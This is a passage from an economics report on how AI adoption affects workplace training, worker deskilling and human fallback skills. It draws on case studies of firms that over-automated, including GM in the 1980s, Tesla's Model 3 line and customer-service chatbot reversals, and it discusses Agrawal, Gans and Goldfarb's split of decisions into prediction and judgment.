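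The rise in promotions is also ambiguous. It fits Garicano and Rayo's prediction of shorter training, in which juniors start on harder work and advance sooner. But promotions would also rise if firms were filling senior posts from their existing juniors and had stopped hiring new ones, and the resulting shortage of experts would appear only years later.

To test Ide's theory, researchers would have to track where individual juniors work, what they learn and what they later earn. No study of AI has done this yet. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. This fits the theory, but the evidence is only anecdotal. Older research on recessions and on hiring by large firms found that where people start their careers affects their pay and skills for years. That supports the claim that moving juniors to weaker employers would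 do lasting harm, but it doesn't show that AI is moving them. Researchers also can't tell from hiring data whether the juniors who do get jobs learn less because they rely on AI.

### Paying for training posts

Governments could pay part of the cost of training that firms no longer recover from juniors' work. Singapore's SkillsFuture program refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in exercising judgment, according to Silicon Continent. In the example at the start of this section, a payment of 20 per junior would be enough to keep the post open and preserve skills worth 100. But a government can't easily tell which posts firms would have kept anyway, or whether a junior is learning. A larger refund also gives firms more reason to hire juniors for work that is neither productive nor instructive.

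A subsidy for every junior hired wouldn't address the problem in Ide's model, where all novices already have jobs. The subsidy would have to go to the positions with the best mentors, which officials would struggle to identify. Loans might work better, because novices would use them to pay for the positions they valued most. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants or loans as one option. Private lenders avoid making these loans because they can't seize a borrower's skills, but a government could collect repayments through the tax system as a share of later income.

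Competing firms could also pay for training jointly, as Silicon Continent suggests, so that it matters less which of them eventually employs the trainee. Firms would still be tempted to stay out and hire other firms' trainees, unless membership were compulsory. Alternatively, trainees could agree to accept lower pay for an extended period after training, as Kellogg Insight describes. That would give firms a reason to train them, but it would tie young workers to one employer, and the firm would need a way to stop them from leaving for a better offer.

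Another approach is to move more training out of firms. Universities could teach students enough to be more useful than AI from their first day at work, which in Garicano and Rayo's model would relieve firms of the training they now have to give away. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) recommends public investment in apprenticeships, in programs that combine classroom and workplace training, and in employment records that workers can take from job to job. These records would help workers prove what they had learned, but they would also help rival firms identify and hire those workers, so without public money the records could make firms even less willing to train.

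## AI use that wears down the skill of the people who check it

Employees who keep their jobs can also lose skill if an AI system does most of the work and they mainly check it. A loan officer who used to assess every application, and now signs off on the software's assessments, gets less practice at recognizing borrowers who won't repay. Over time, despite her experience, she may become worse at catching the software's mistakes.

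### How skill fades as AI does more of the work

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a single worker and a manager who decides what share of her work, u, to give to AI. Her output is

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where S is her current skill. She does the share 1 − u herself, and her output on it depends entirely on her skill. On the rest, AI adds α whoever uses it, plus βS, which is larger for skilled workers because they get more out of the tool. The term γu means that AI becomes less useful as it takes on more of the work.

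Her skill changes each year by

κ[(1 − u)S̄ − S]

where S̄ is the skill she would reach without AI and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. If AI does a quarter of the work, her skill drifts toward three quarters of S̄. When κ is 0.3, it covers half the remaining distance every 2.3 years.

Suppose that S̄, α, β and γ all equal 1, so that output is S + u − u². Without AI, output is 1.00. A manager who ignored the effect on skill would give AI half the work. Output would rise to 1.25 at first, then fall to 0.75 as the worker's skill halved.

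A fully informed manager who discounts the future at 10 percent a year (δ = 0.1) would hand much less work to AI. Each percentage point of work handed over eventually lowers skill by one point. Because that loss arrives gradually, the manager gives it κ/(κ + δ), or 75 percent, of the weight of an immediate loss. The manager therefore hands over work until the immediate gain from the next point, 1 − 2u, falls to 0.75, which happens when AI does 12.5 percent of the work. Output rises to about 1.11 at first, drops below 1.00 after about seven years, and settles at about 0.98.

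In this example, the early gains from AI outweigh the later losses. Total discounted output is 10.16 with AI and 10.00 without it, so the manager isn't making a mistake by using AI, and a warning about deskilling wouldn't change the decision.

The long-run loss is also small, and changing α alone can't make it larger. The worker ends up less productive only if the tool is moderately useful, with α between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range the manager doesn't use AI at all, and above it output stays higher than it was without AI.

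### When the manager's horizon is shorter than the worker's

Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which a worker ends up worse off over her whole career than if her firm had never adopted AI. This can happen only when someone else, with different interests, decides how much AI she uses, because a worker who decided for herself could always choose to use none.

A manager who expects to leave in three years gets the early gains and leaves before most of the skill loss occurs. The table applies Caosun and Aral's formulas to the example above for managers with different time horizons. The last column shows the value to a worker who plans ten years ahead.

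| Manager's horizon | Share of work given to AI | Output at first | Output in the long run | Value to the worker (10.00 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (δ = 0.10) | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| 3 years (δ = 0.33) | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| 1 year (δ = 1.00) | 38% | 1.24 | 0.85 | 9.48 |

The worker falls into the trap once the manager's discount rate passes 30 percent. The firm's owners also lose if they are as patient as the worker, because the last column shows discounted output. This is over-delegation in the private sense, caused by a conflict inside the firm.

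The worker can fall into the trap even if the manager is as patient as she is. Her skill may help her find another job, or she may enjoy having it, and the firm has no reason to count either benefit. In the example, she is worse off with AI than without it if these benefits are worth more than a sixth of what her skill produces at work.

The model probably overstates how soon she would feel the loss, because it treats her output as her income. An employee on a fixed salary might not notice it until she looked for another job.

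The outcome can be much worse when β is low, meaning that AI contributes about the same whoever uses it. Less skilled workers then gain the most from AI, so they use it more and lose skill faster, which makes them rely on it still more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, full skill is 5. Workers who start above about 1.67 eventually reach it, while those who start below lose all their skill. If the manager is slightly more impatient, a worker who would have reached full skill can end up with none.

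Managers can't detect the problem from output figures, which rise at first whether or not the long-run effect is good. Caosun and Aral suggest testing workers periodically without AI and tying managers' bonuses to how their staff's skills develop over several years. They also suggest having people reason through a case before they see the AI's answer, though that reduces output in the short term.

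*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and finds an even longer delay. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032 and has lost 9 percent by 2050, but its capacity to do work that AI can't do has fallen by 41 percent in 2035. These dates depend on an assumed path of adoption and on how quickly AI absorbs experts' knowledge, which nobody has measured.

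In both models, using AI is assumed to always reduce practice and never teach the user anything. But in a customer support study that Garicano describes, an AI assistant helped novices learn faster. Caosun and Aral also acknowledge that a programmer who stops writing routine code may become better at designing systems.

### Weaker judgment in the decisions that remain

In Caosun and Aral's model, the worker loses skill at the task she shares with AI. Acemoglu (2021) argues in *Harms of AI* that automating some decisions can also weaken human judgment in the rest. A loan officer may learn from easy applications what a normal borrower looks like, and use that knowledge to judge difficult applications.

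Suppose a bank's software takes over 800 easy applications out of every 1,000 and saves $20 on each, or $16,000. If the loan officers then lose an extra $100 on each of the 200 difficult ones because they are out of practice, those losses come to $20,000, and the bank is $4,000 worse off than it would be without the software. The bank would still consider the software a success if it looked only at the 800 easy applications.

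This argument is theoretical, and Acemoglu wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms the paper describes were imminent or substantial. He wanted to study them early because they might become hard or impossible to reverse.

### Evidence from colonoscopy and coding

The most widely cited clinical evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centers that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

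Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign that the doctors' behavior had really changed.

But the study wasn't randomized, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that time trends, seasons or a different mix of patients could explain the result. If doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining procedures would fall even if nobody lost any skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so heavier workloads might be responsible.

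Gradual forgetting also doesn't easily explain how fast detection declined. In Caosun and Aral's example, a worker who gave AI all her work for three months would lose about 7 percent of her skill. Detection in Poland fell by about 21 percent, even though doctors still did nearly half the procedures without AI. Either skill fades much faster than in the example, whose numbers are only illustrative, or the doctors were paying less attention for some other reason.

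A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure than adenoma detection.

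| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase, their detection rate without AI was about the same at the end as at the start.

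This study is better designed to measure lost skill, because it observed the same doctors after they lost access to the AI. But it was small, and most doctors used the AI for only about 100 procedures. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI also didn't improve their detection while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

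The clearest experimental evidence comes from programmers, though it concerns learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reports that those with AI weren't significantly more productive and scored 17 percent lower on a later test of understanding, reading and debugging code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect size as 0.738 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average developer who used AI did worse than about three quarters of those who didn't.

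Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand learned more than those who just delegated. The experiment assigned access to AI but not how people used it, so the more motivated developers may have chosen to engage more. It also covered only one learning task, so it can't show whether the gap would last after months on the job.

Research on students is mixed. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite a study in which high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but scored below their classmates once they lost access. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites calculators as a more encouraging precedent. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But chatbots may not have the same benefit, because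 they can also work out which calculation to do, which a calculator leaves to the student.

People can also perform worse alongside AI without having lost any skill. In Aouad and colleagues' model, workers put in less effort when AI does more, and a better system can lower average output if it fails as often as the old one. Suppose a system works 90 percent of the time, and output is 100 when it works and 80 when it fails. An upgrade raises output to 102 when the system works, but people now check less carefully, so output falls to 50 when it fails. Average output drops from 98 to 96.8. Unlike lost skill, this problem would disappear as soon as people paid attention again.

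### When a human fallback is worth its cost

Lost skill may not matter if AI does the job better than a person did. In the example with a 10 percent discount rate, the manager hands over all the work once α reaches 2.75. The worker's skill then falls to zero, but output settles at 1.75, compared with the 1.00 she produced alone, so keeping her in practice would not be worthwhile by the model's measure.

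That model leaves out the possibility that AI sometimes stops working, which Singh and colleagues include in a two-period model. When the AI works, it outperforms the worker, so involving her lowers output, but when it fails, she has to do the task alone. In the first period, the firm decides how much to involve her, knowing that this affects her skill in the second.

In this model, the firm decides how much human skill to preserve based on how often the AI will fail. A more reliable AI reduces the value of a human fallback, but an AI that becomes much more capable and still fails just as often leaves that value unchanged. In the paper's illustration, the AI fails 45 percent of the time at first and 35 percent later, and the formulas imply that the firm aims for a worker about half as productive as the first period's AI. If the later failure rate were below about 10 percent, the firm would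 let everyone's skill fade.

A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers get less practice at handling failures. At the rates of learning and forgetting in the illustration, a worker needs 57 percent of full involvement to keep her skill when the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and 92 percent when it fails 5 percent of the time.

A single firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because bringing them up to a useful level costs the least. Workers who can change jobs may prefer employers that build their skills, which can lead firms to give the practice to their more skilled workers instead. But if workers give little weight to skill-building when they choose jobs, mobility reduces a firm's investment in skills, because the firm loses those skills when workers leave.

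The value of a fallback also depends on the cost of each failure. Suppose a bank's software can't handle 1 percent of 100,000 applications a year, and on each of those 1,000, an officer in good practice earns the bank $80 more than one who is out of practice. Keeping officers in practice is then worth $80,000 a year to the bank, so it would pay for this if the annual cost were $50,000. If the failure rate falls to 0.5 percent, practice is worth only $40,000 and the bank stops paying for it. But if a practiced officer also spares each of those applicants an average of $40 in harm, the total benefit is $60,000. The bank would then be delegating too much from society's point of view, even though its decision was right for its owners.

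This calculation assumes that the bank knows when its software has failed, as firms do in Singh and colleagues' model. An outage is obvious, but when the software refuses a creditworthy applicant, the records look the same as they would for a correct refusal. Noticing the error takes skill, and as officers lose that skill, they report fewer errors. The bank may then conclude that the software has become more reliable and that it needs its officers even less.

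A firm also can't wait for a serious failure before rebuilding skill. In Caosun and Aral's example, recovering half of what a worker has lost takes 2.3 years of unassisted work, and about seven years in occupations where people learn a third as fast. The firm could hire someone from outside instead, unless its competitors had let their own employees' skills fade too. Caosun and Aral note that no single firm has an incentive to prevent that wider loss.

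## General Motors in the 1980s, Tesla in 2018 and other firms that automated to their own cost

Skills that fade because employees rely on AI may not affect a firm's results for years, but some firms have automated in ways that hurt them much sooner. The basic task model rules out such mistakes because it assumes that a firm knows exactly what a machine costs and what it can do. General Motors and Tesla both bought machines that performed worse than they expected.

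### General Motors under Roger Smith

Roger Smith became chief executive of General Motors (GM) in 1981, when Japanese carmakers were winning US customers with small, reliable and competitively priced cars. He blamed GM's labor costs and set out to replace workers with robots. The Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of his plan to automate and modernize GM at $40 billion to $45 billion. Annual spending on new technology and automation rose from $6 billion in 1983 to $10 billion in 1985.

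Accounts of GM's total spending differ. Helper and Henderson (2014) count more than $45 billion between 1980 and 1985, but their figure includes the purchase of other companies. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives twice as much over ten years. GM's finance chief said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion on its car business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion by 1989, for a total of nearly $80 billion. The robots alone probably cost much less than any of these sums.

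GM's new assembly plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, had some of the worst problems. A web history hosted by the University of Texas, which relies on press reports from 1991, describes robots that smashed cars, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere. The driverless carts often broke down. Computers that monitored the machines produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots. A year after it opened, the plant was still running at half its capacity.

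GM's internal reports in 1985 found that the Japanese cost advantage hadn't changed after four years of heavy spending. By 1986 GM had the highest costs in the industry and earned 38 percent less per vehicle than Ford, according to the Tuck case study. The study also cites research by Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan that found productivity in GM's plants, already behind Toyota's, declined further between 1984 and 1991.

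Helper and Henderson also blame GM's troubles on poorly designed cars and weak management of suppliers, whose parts were about ten times as likely to be defective as those from Japanese suppliers. They cite an estimate that direct labor made up only 10 percent of GM's costs and purchased parts 70 percent. If so, eliminating a third of direct labor would have cut total costs by only about 3 percent, not counting the cost of the machines.

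### What Toyota achieved with GM's old workers

In 1984, GM and Toyota reopened a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota ran the joint venture, called NUMMI, with the same union and mostly the same workers. The manufacturing technology was not much different from before (*Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*), and Toyota did not turn NUMMI into a high-tech factory like Hamtramck (University of Texas, *Failure Reasons*).

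John Krafcik, who had worked at NUMMI as a quality engineer, compared it with three other plants in 1986. The table shows his results as reported in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* (Adler 1992). A higher reliability score is better.

| Plant | Hours of labor per car | Consumer Reports reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 2.6–3.0 |
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 2.1–3.0 |
| NUMMI | 20.8 | 3.6–3.8 |
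| Toyota Takaoka, Japan | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

Part of the gap reflects differences in the cars, the welding equipment and workers' breaks. After Krafcik corrected for these, Framingham needed 30.8 hours and NUMMI 19.6. Helper and Henderson report 130 assembly defects per 100 cars at Framingham and 45 at Takaoka. Adler gives a broader measure for NUMMI, the number of problems owners reported in their first 90 days. In 1989 it was 117 per 100 cars, compared with an industry average of 151.

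Krafcik chose Framingham because its products and technology were fairly similar to NUMMI's, so his comparison shows how much a plant could gain by organizing work differently, with little change in its machines. He didn't include Hamtramck, so his figures can't show how GM's most automated plants performed.

At NUMMI, teams of workers wrote and revised the detailed instructions for their own jobs, work that GM had employed 82 industrial engineers to do at Fremont. Workers could stop the line when they noticed a fault. Absenteeism fell from about 25 percent under GM to 2.5 percent.

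Adler also considers other explanations. Many of the workers had been unemployed and feared losing their jobs again, but the union's bargaining chairman replied that workers at many other plants had been through closures and layoffs without improving as much. Applicants also went through three days of tests. The cars may also have been easier to build, which is harder to rule out because Toyota designed the cars that both NUMMI and Takaoka made.

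### Why robots paid less in some plants than in others

Krafcik's comparison grew into an international study of car plants (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) used data from 62 plants to test whether the benefits of automation depend on how a plant organizes work. They distinguished mass production, which relies on specialists and large stocks of parts, from lean production, which keeps stocks small and trains ordinary workers to find and fix problems. They measured the share of welding, painting and assembly steps that machines performed, and grouped the plants by whether they were above or below the average of 24.4 percent.

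| Type of plant | Hours of labor per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production, less automated | 41 | 104 |
| Mass production, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated (very few plants) | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, more automated | 22 | 49 |

More automated plants had better results under both systems, so automation wasn't useless in plants organized like GM's. But labor hours don't include the cost of the machines. Suppose labor costs $25 an hour and a plant makes 200,000 cars a year. Saving 11 hours per car is worth $55 million a year, and the plant loses money if its extra machines cost more than that. A highly automated mass-production plant that matched the lean plants would save another 8 hours per car and avoid 30 defects per 100 cars, without buying more robots.

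MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a plant needs lean production to use high levels of automation effectively. These averages support that only weakly, because automation was associated with 11 fewer hours in mass-production plants and 13 fewer in lean ones. A comparison of two smaller groups is more persuasive. Six plants with high productivity but poor quality had automated 32 percent of steps, close to the 36 percent in the six best plants on both measures, but they averaged only 35 on a 100-point scale of lean organization, while the best plants averaged 82. However, the study compares different plants at one time, and Japanese companies ran all six of the best plants, which may have had other advantages.

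The two researchers also explain how a plant's organization could affect what a robot is worth. In a mass-production plant, specialists or the robot's supplier install it, fix the early faults, and take what they have learned to the next job. In a lean plant, the workers who will operate the robot often do this themselves and keep improving it afterward. Faults also show up sooner when a plant keeps less inventory. If a robot damages a part at a plant with two weeks of inventory, as Framingham had, the damage may go unnoticed for days. Takaoka kept two hours' worth, so workers would have noticed almost immediately.

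### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla tried to build its Model 3 electric car in an unusually automated factory. It had more than 450,000 reservations and aimed to make 5,000 cars a week, and later 10,000, but in the first quarter of 2018 it made 9,766, or about 750 a week. On April 13, its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted in a television interview that Tesla had used too many robots (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). He then wrote online that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his.

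Tesla (2018) reported that the problems that quarter were limited to parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials around the factory, and two steps of general assembly. It replaced full automation there with manual or partly automated work. Musk considered one machine that placed fiberglass mats on top of battery packs silly, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018). In June he told shareholders that Tesla had tried to automate tasks that are very easy for people but hard for robots (Fortune, 2018).

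A few bad machines could do so much damage because a production line moves only as fast as its slowest step. If one step can handle 2,000 cars a week and every other step can handle 5,000, the factory makes 2,000. Automating slightly past the cutoff costs a firm almost nothing in the task model, where each task's cost is separate, but on a production line a robot that saves a few workers' wages can leave everyone else with nothing to do.

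Output rose quickly after the change. In its best week before a planned shutdown in April, Tesla made 2,270 Model 3s and 2,024 of its two other models. In the last week of June it made about 7,000 cars of all three models, 63 percent more, according to Tesla (2018). If output of the other two stayed near 2,000, Tesla reached its Model 3 target. The gross margin on the Model 3, the share of its price left after production costs, rose from slightly negative to slightly positive over the same period. Tesla (2019) put it at about 20 percent a year later.

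These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from removing robots. Tesla also improved its original battery lines and stopped production several times to fix other constraints, and output normally rises as a factory's staff get used to building a new car. Tesla described the switch to manual work as temporary and expected it to lower its margin for a while. It also said automation had made the Model 3 its highest-quality car and relieved workers of awkward jobs such as installing seats. By Tesla's account, it had automated a few steps too early, but most of its automation was successful.

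### Reversals in customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant could do the work of about 700 customer service employees and would add about $40 million to annual profit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told Bloomberg that focusing too much on costs had lowered service quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025 but still uses AI for routine questions.

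Most of the evidence on Klarna comes from the company itself, including the estimates of 700 employees and $40 million and the judgment that quality fell. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* reports a sharp fall in customer satisfaction but gives no figure. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether Klarna lost money overall or saved less than it had hoped.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself much faster. It cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said that calls were rising and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. On August 21 the bank withdrew the cuts and conceded that it still needed the jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. The article gives no independent count of calls. The reversal shows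 that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, but it doesn't show whether the bot was useful.

Ford is a less clear example than headlines about rehiring suggest. The company said that, after AI tools for quality control fell short, it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford hasn't said it had dismissed all of them because of AI. Ford then ranked first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of new-car quality, but it credits both AI and the engineers for its gains.

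### Why a firm would harm itself

Wage savings are easier to count than most of the costs of automation. Robert Lutz, a former executive at GM, Ford and Chrysler, blamed American manufacturers' accounting methods, which treated any reduction in labor as a reduction in costs but missed the cost of the machines and the expensive technicians who maintained them. Suppose a plant cuts assembly wages by $5 million a year but spends $4 million a year on machines and $2 million a year on technicians. Its costs rise by $1 million a year, though the assembly manager can report a $5 million saving.

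Lower quality and lost flexibility are even harder to measure. A customer who gives up on a chatbot may leave without complaining, and the firm may never connect the lost sale to the chatbot. In the Associated Press' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester points out that employees also do useful work outside their job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. A firm that compares the AI only with the job description will overestimate the saving.

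These errors matter more when managers' careers depend on savings that are easy to count. Trade magazines named Smith man of the year while the robots were performing badly. An executive at SHL, which develops employment tests, suggests that shareholders may welcome job cuts linked to AI, which makes it embarrassing for managers to admit that they need the workers back. Like the short-sighted manager in Caosun and Aral's model, a manager who expects to change jobs soon has even less reason to worry about problems that appear later.

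Overconfidence played a part at GM. Smith believed that robots could do anything, and one insider said he didn't want to hear about the limits of technology. GM also had the money to act on this belief. Ford and Chrysler were nearly bankrupt in the early 1980s, so they automated more slowly and avoided GM's problems, according to *Failure Reasons*. But Helper and Henderson doubt that GM simply had bad managers, since people at the time rated Smith among the best executives in the country. They argue that GM's long success led its managers to deny or misread the threat from Japan.

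Firms may also automate because others do. The Tuck case study compares GM's enthusiasm for robots to a business fad, and quotes a remark that the question in those days was how many robots a company had. Copying rivals can be sensible if they know more about a technology, but it spreads mistakes if they are copying too. But imitation is a weak explanation for GM, because the company was automating ahead of its American rivals. It may explain more about firms that adopted AI after hearing claims like Klarna's.

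### What allowed firms to correct the mistake

Tesla could count its cars every week and see which step was holding up the line. It could also find workers to do simple tasks by hand, and Musk had the authority to reverse his own decision. At Commonwealth Bank, overtime and waiting calls were visible within weeks, and the union had a strong motive to publicize them. Klarna's problem was harder to see because it was in the quality of conversations, not their number.

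GM had clear evidence of failure and kept spending. In 1986, its finance chief warned that profits seemed to fall as investment rose, and that GM could have bought both Toyota and Nissan for what it still planned to spend. The board continued to approve Smith's plans. By then, GM's own managers held as many as 41 percent of the board seats. Three in five of the outside directors owned fewer than 1,000 shares, so they had little of their own money at stake. GM could see at NUMMI how a better-organized plant worked, but many managers elsewhere in the company dismissed its methods as irrelevant.

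Firms can reverse course more cheaply if they keep their staff. When Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that handled 47 percent of customer enquiries, it retrained many of the affected employees as interior design advisers. If the chatbot failed, the company would still have people who knew the customers. Rehiring doesn't solve the problem once the skill has faded across a whole industry. Handing decisions to AI may be even harder to reverse, because a bank, for example, can't count the good borrowers it has refused the way Tesla counts the cars it makes.

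### Whether these cases are typical

A collection of famous cases will overstate how often automation goes wrong, because failures like GM's and dramatic reversals are memorable. But companies have reasons to hide their mistakes. The Associated Press notes that firms don't always announce when they bring work back to people, and that nobody knows how common such reversals are.

Failing to automate when it would save money attracts even less attention than automating by mistake, because there is no failing machine for people to see. Suppose a worker costs 100 and a firm's estimates of what machines cost are off by 10 in either direction. If a machine actually costs 105, the firm will buy it whenever it underestimates the cost, and lose 5. If a machine costs 95, the firm will reject it whenever it overestimates the cost, and miss a saving of 5. The two mistakes are equally expensive.

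The car plant study is less vulnerable to this problem because it didn't select plants for having failed. It found that more automated plants generally needed less labor and had fewer defects. GM was still adding robots in 2026, when it installed new ones that work alongside people at its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, according to the Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*.

Surveys of how often employers reverse AI job cuts give high figures that are hard to interpret. Robert Half, a staffing firm, found that 32 percent of about 2,000 US hiring managers said their organizations had eliminated a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. A manager at a large company could give that answer because of a single job, and Robert Half profits when companies hire. *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* (MHL News, 2026) reports that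 the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20 percent had cut staff because of AI. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that made such cuts will rehire by 2027.

Some firms have made large cuts without any reported reversal. Salesforce's chief executive said the company had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, according to People Matters. In another Gartner survey, of 350 large organizations, deeper job cuts weren't associated with better financial results. That is evidence against large average gains from deeper cuts, but it doesn't show that the cuts were harmful.

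Evidence on whether AI pays off across firms is also mixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, based on a survey of nearly 750 executives, reports gains in labor productivity. In another survey, reported by Fortune, nearly 90 percent of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over three years. Rice (2026) cites a 15 percent productivity gain from AI in customer support. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank reversed themselves in the same kind of work. Rice considers it unsettled whether such gains show up in firms' accounts.

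The difference may depend on the firm as much as on the AI. *Position* (2026) argues that an organization with the wrong mix of staff will miss the benefits of AI whether it measures output, quality or worker satisfaction. MacDuffie and Krafcik made a similar argument about robots, using data from 62 plants. Nobody has yet published a comparable study that measures the cost of AI systems and the quality of service in the same way across customer service centers.

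## Prediction, judgment and who holds the decision

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, into prediction and judgment. Prediction is estimating an unknown fact from data, such as how likely an applicant is to repay. Judgment is working out how good or bad each outcome would be. They argue that recent advances in AI make prediction cheaper, and assume that only people can exercise judgment.

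Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. If the bank knew for certain, it would approve every honest payment and refuse every fraud. If it predicts a 5 percent chance of fraud, it also has to judge what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose approving a fraud costs $100. If refusing an honest customer costs $10, the bank should approve the payment, because approving loses $5 on average and refusing loses $9.50. If refusing an honest customer costs only $2, the bank should refuse, even though the predicted chance of fraud is the same.

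### When better prediction makes judgment more valuable

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a person chooses between a safe option and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. She can work out the risky option's payoff in a given state, but this takes time, and the delay reduces the value of whatever she then chooses. If she knows from a prediction which state will occur, she has to think about only that one.

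Suppose the safe option pays 10 and the risky one pays either 14 or nothing. There are two equally likely states, and in each the risky option has an even chance of paying 14. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example. The cost of judgment is the share of the payoff that the decision-maker loses to delay each time she thinks through a state.

| Cost of judgment | Payoff without prediction | Payoff with prediction | Value of prediction |
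|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 10.2 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| 0% | 11.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

At a cost of 20 percent, judgment is too slow to be worthwhile, and she takes the safe option even if she knows the state. At 10 percent, judgment is worthwhile only with a prediction. Prediction and judgment are complements in this range, meaning that improving one raises the value of improving the other. Once the cost falls below about 6 percent, she exercises judgment even without a prediction, and may think through both states. Making judgment faster then helps her more when she has no prediction, so the two become substitutes.

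*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of judgment, noticing hidden opportunities and noticing hidden costs, and finds that better prediction makes the first less valuable and the second more valuable. For example, a cautious bank with poor predictions refuses most unfamiliar applicants, so a loan officer's judgment changes the outcome only when she finds a hidden reason to approve. With good predictions, the bank approves everyone the software rates highly, and her judgment matters when she finds a hidden reason to refuse. Her most useful role becomes stopping bad loans, which she can do only if she still has the power to overrule the software.

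### When software can take over the whole decision

People can sometimes exercise judgment in advance. If a bank knows what it wants to do in every situation, programmers can write those choices down, and the software only has to predict which situation the bank is in. Agrawal and colleagues explain self-driving cars this way. It is fairly easy to describe what a car should do once the software has identified what is around it, so better prediction was enough to automate driving.

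They speculate that firms will automate decisions in the most common situations and in those that software can't identify. In common ones, experience has shown which action is best. When nobody can tell what situation they are in, the best choice is often a default, such as refusing the loan, and a machine can apply a default as well as a person can. People would decide the cases in between, which software can identify but which are too rare for anyone to have worked out the right answer in advance.

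Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. It has a policy for 850 of them, its software can't classify 50, and officers decide the other 100. If better software can classify 30 of the 50, officers will have 130 to decide. But the bank can then study those decisions and turn some of them into rules. Better prediction can therefore require more human judgment at first and help the bank automate some of it later.

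### A loan that pays the lender and costs society

Judgment about an outcome depends on whose gains and losses count. Suppose a loan has a 0.94 chance of being repaid, in which case it produces a gain of 10 for the lender. A default costs 200 in total, of which the lender bears 50 and other people bear 150. The value of approving the loan is then

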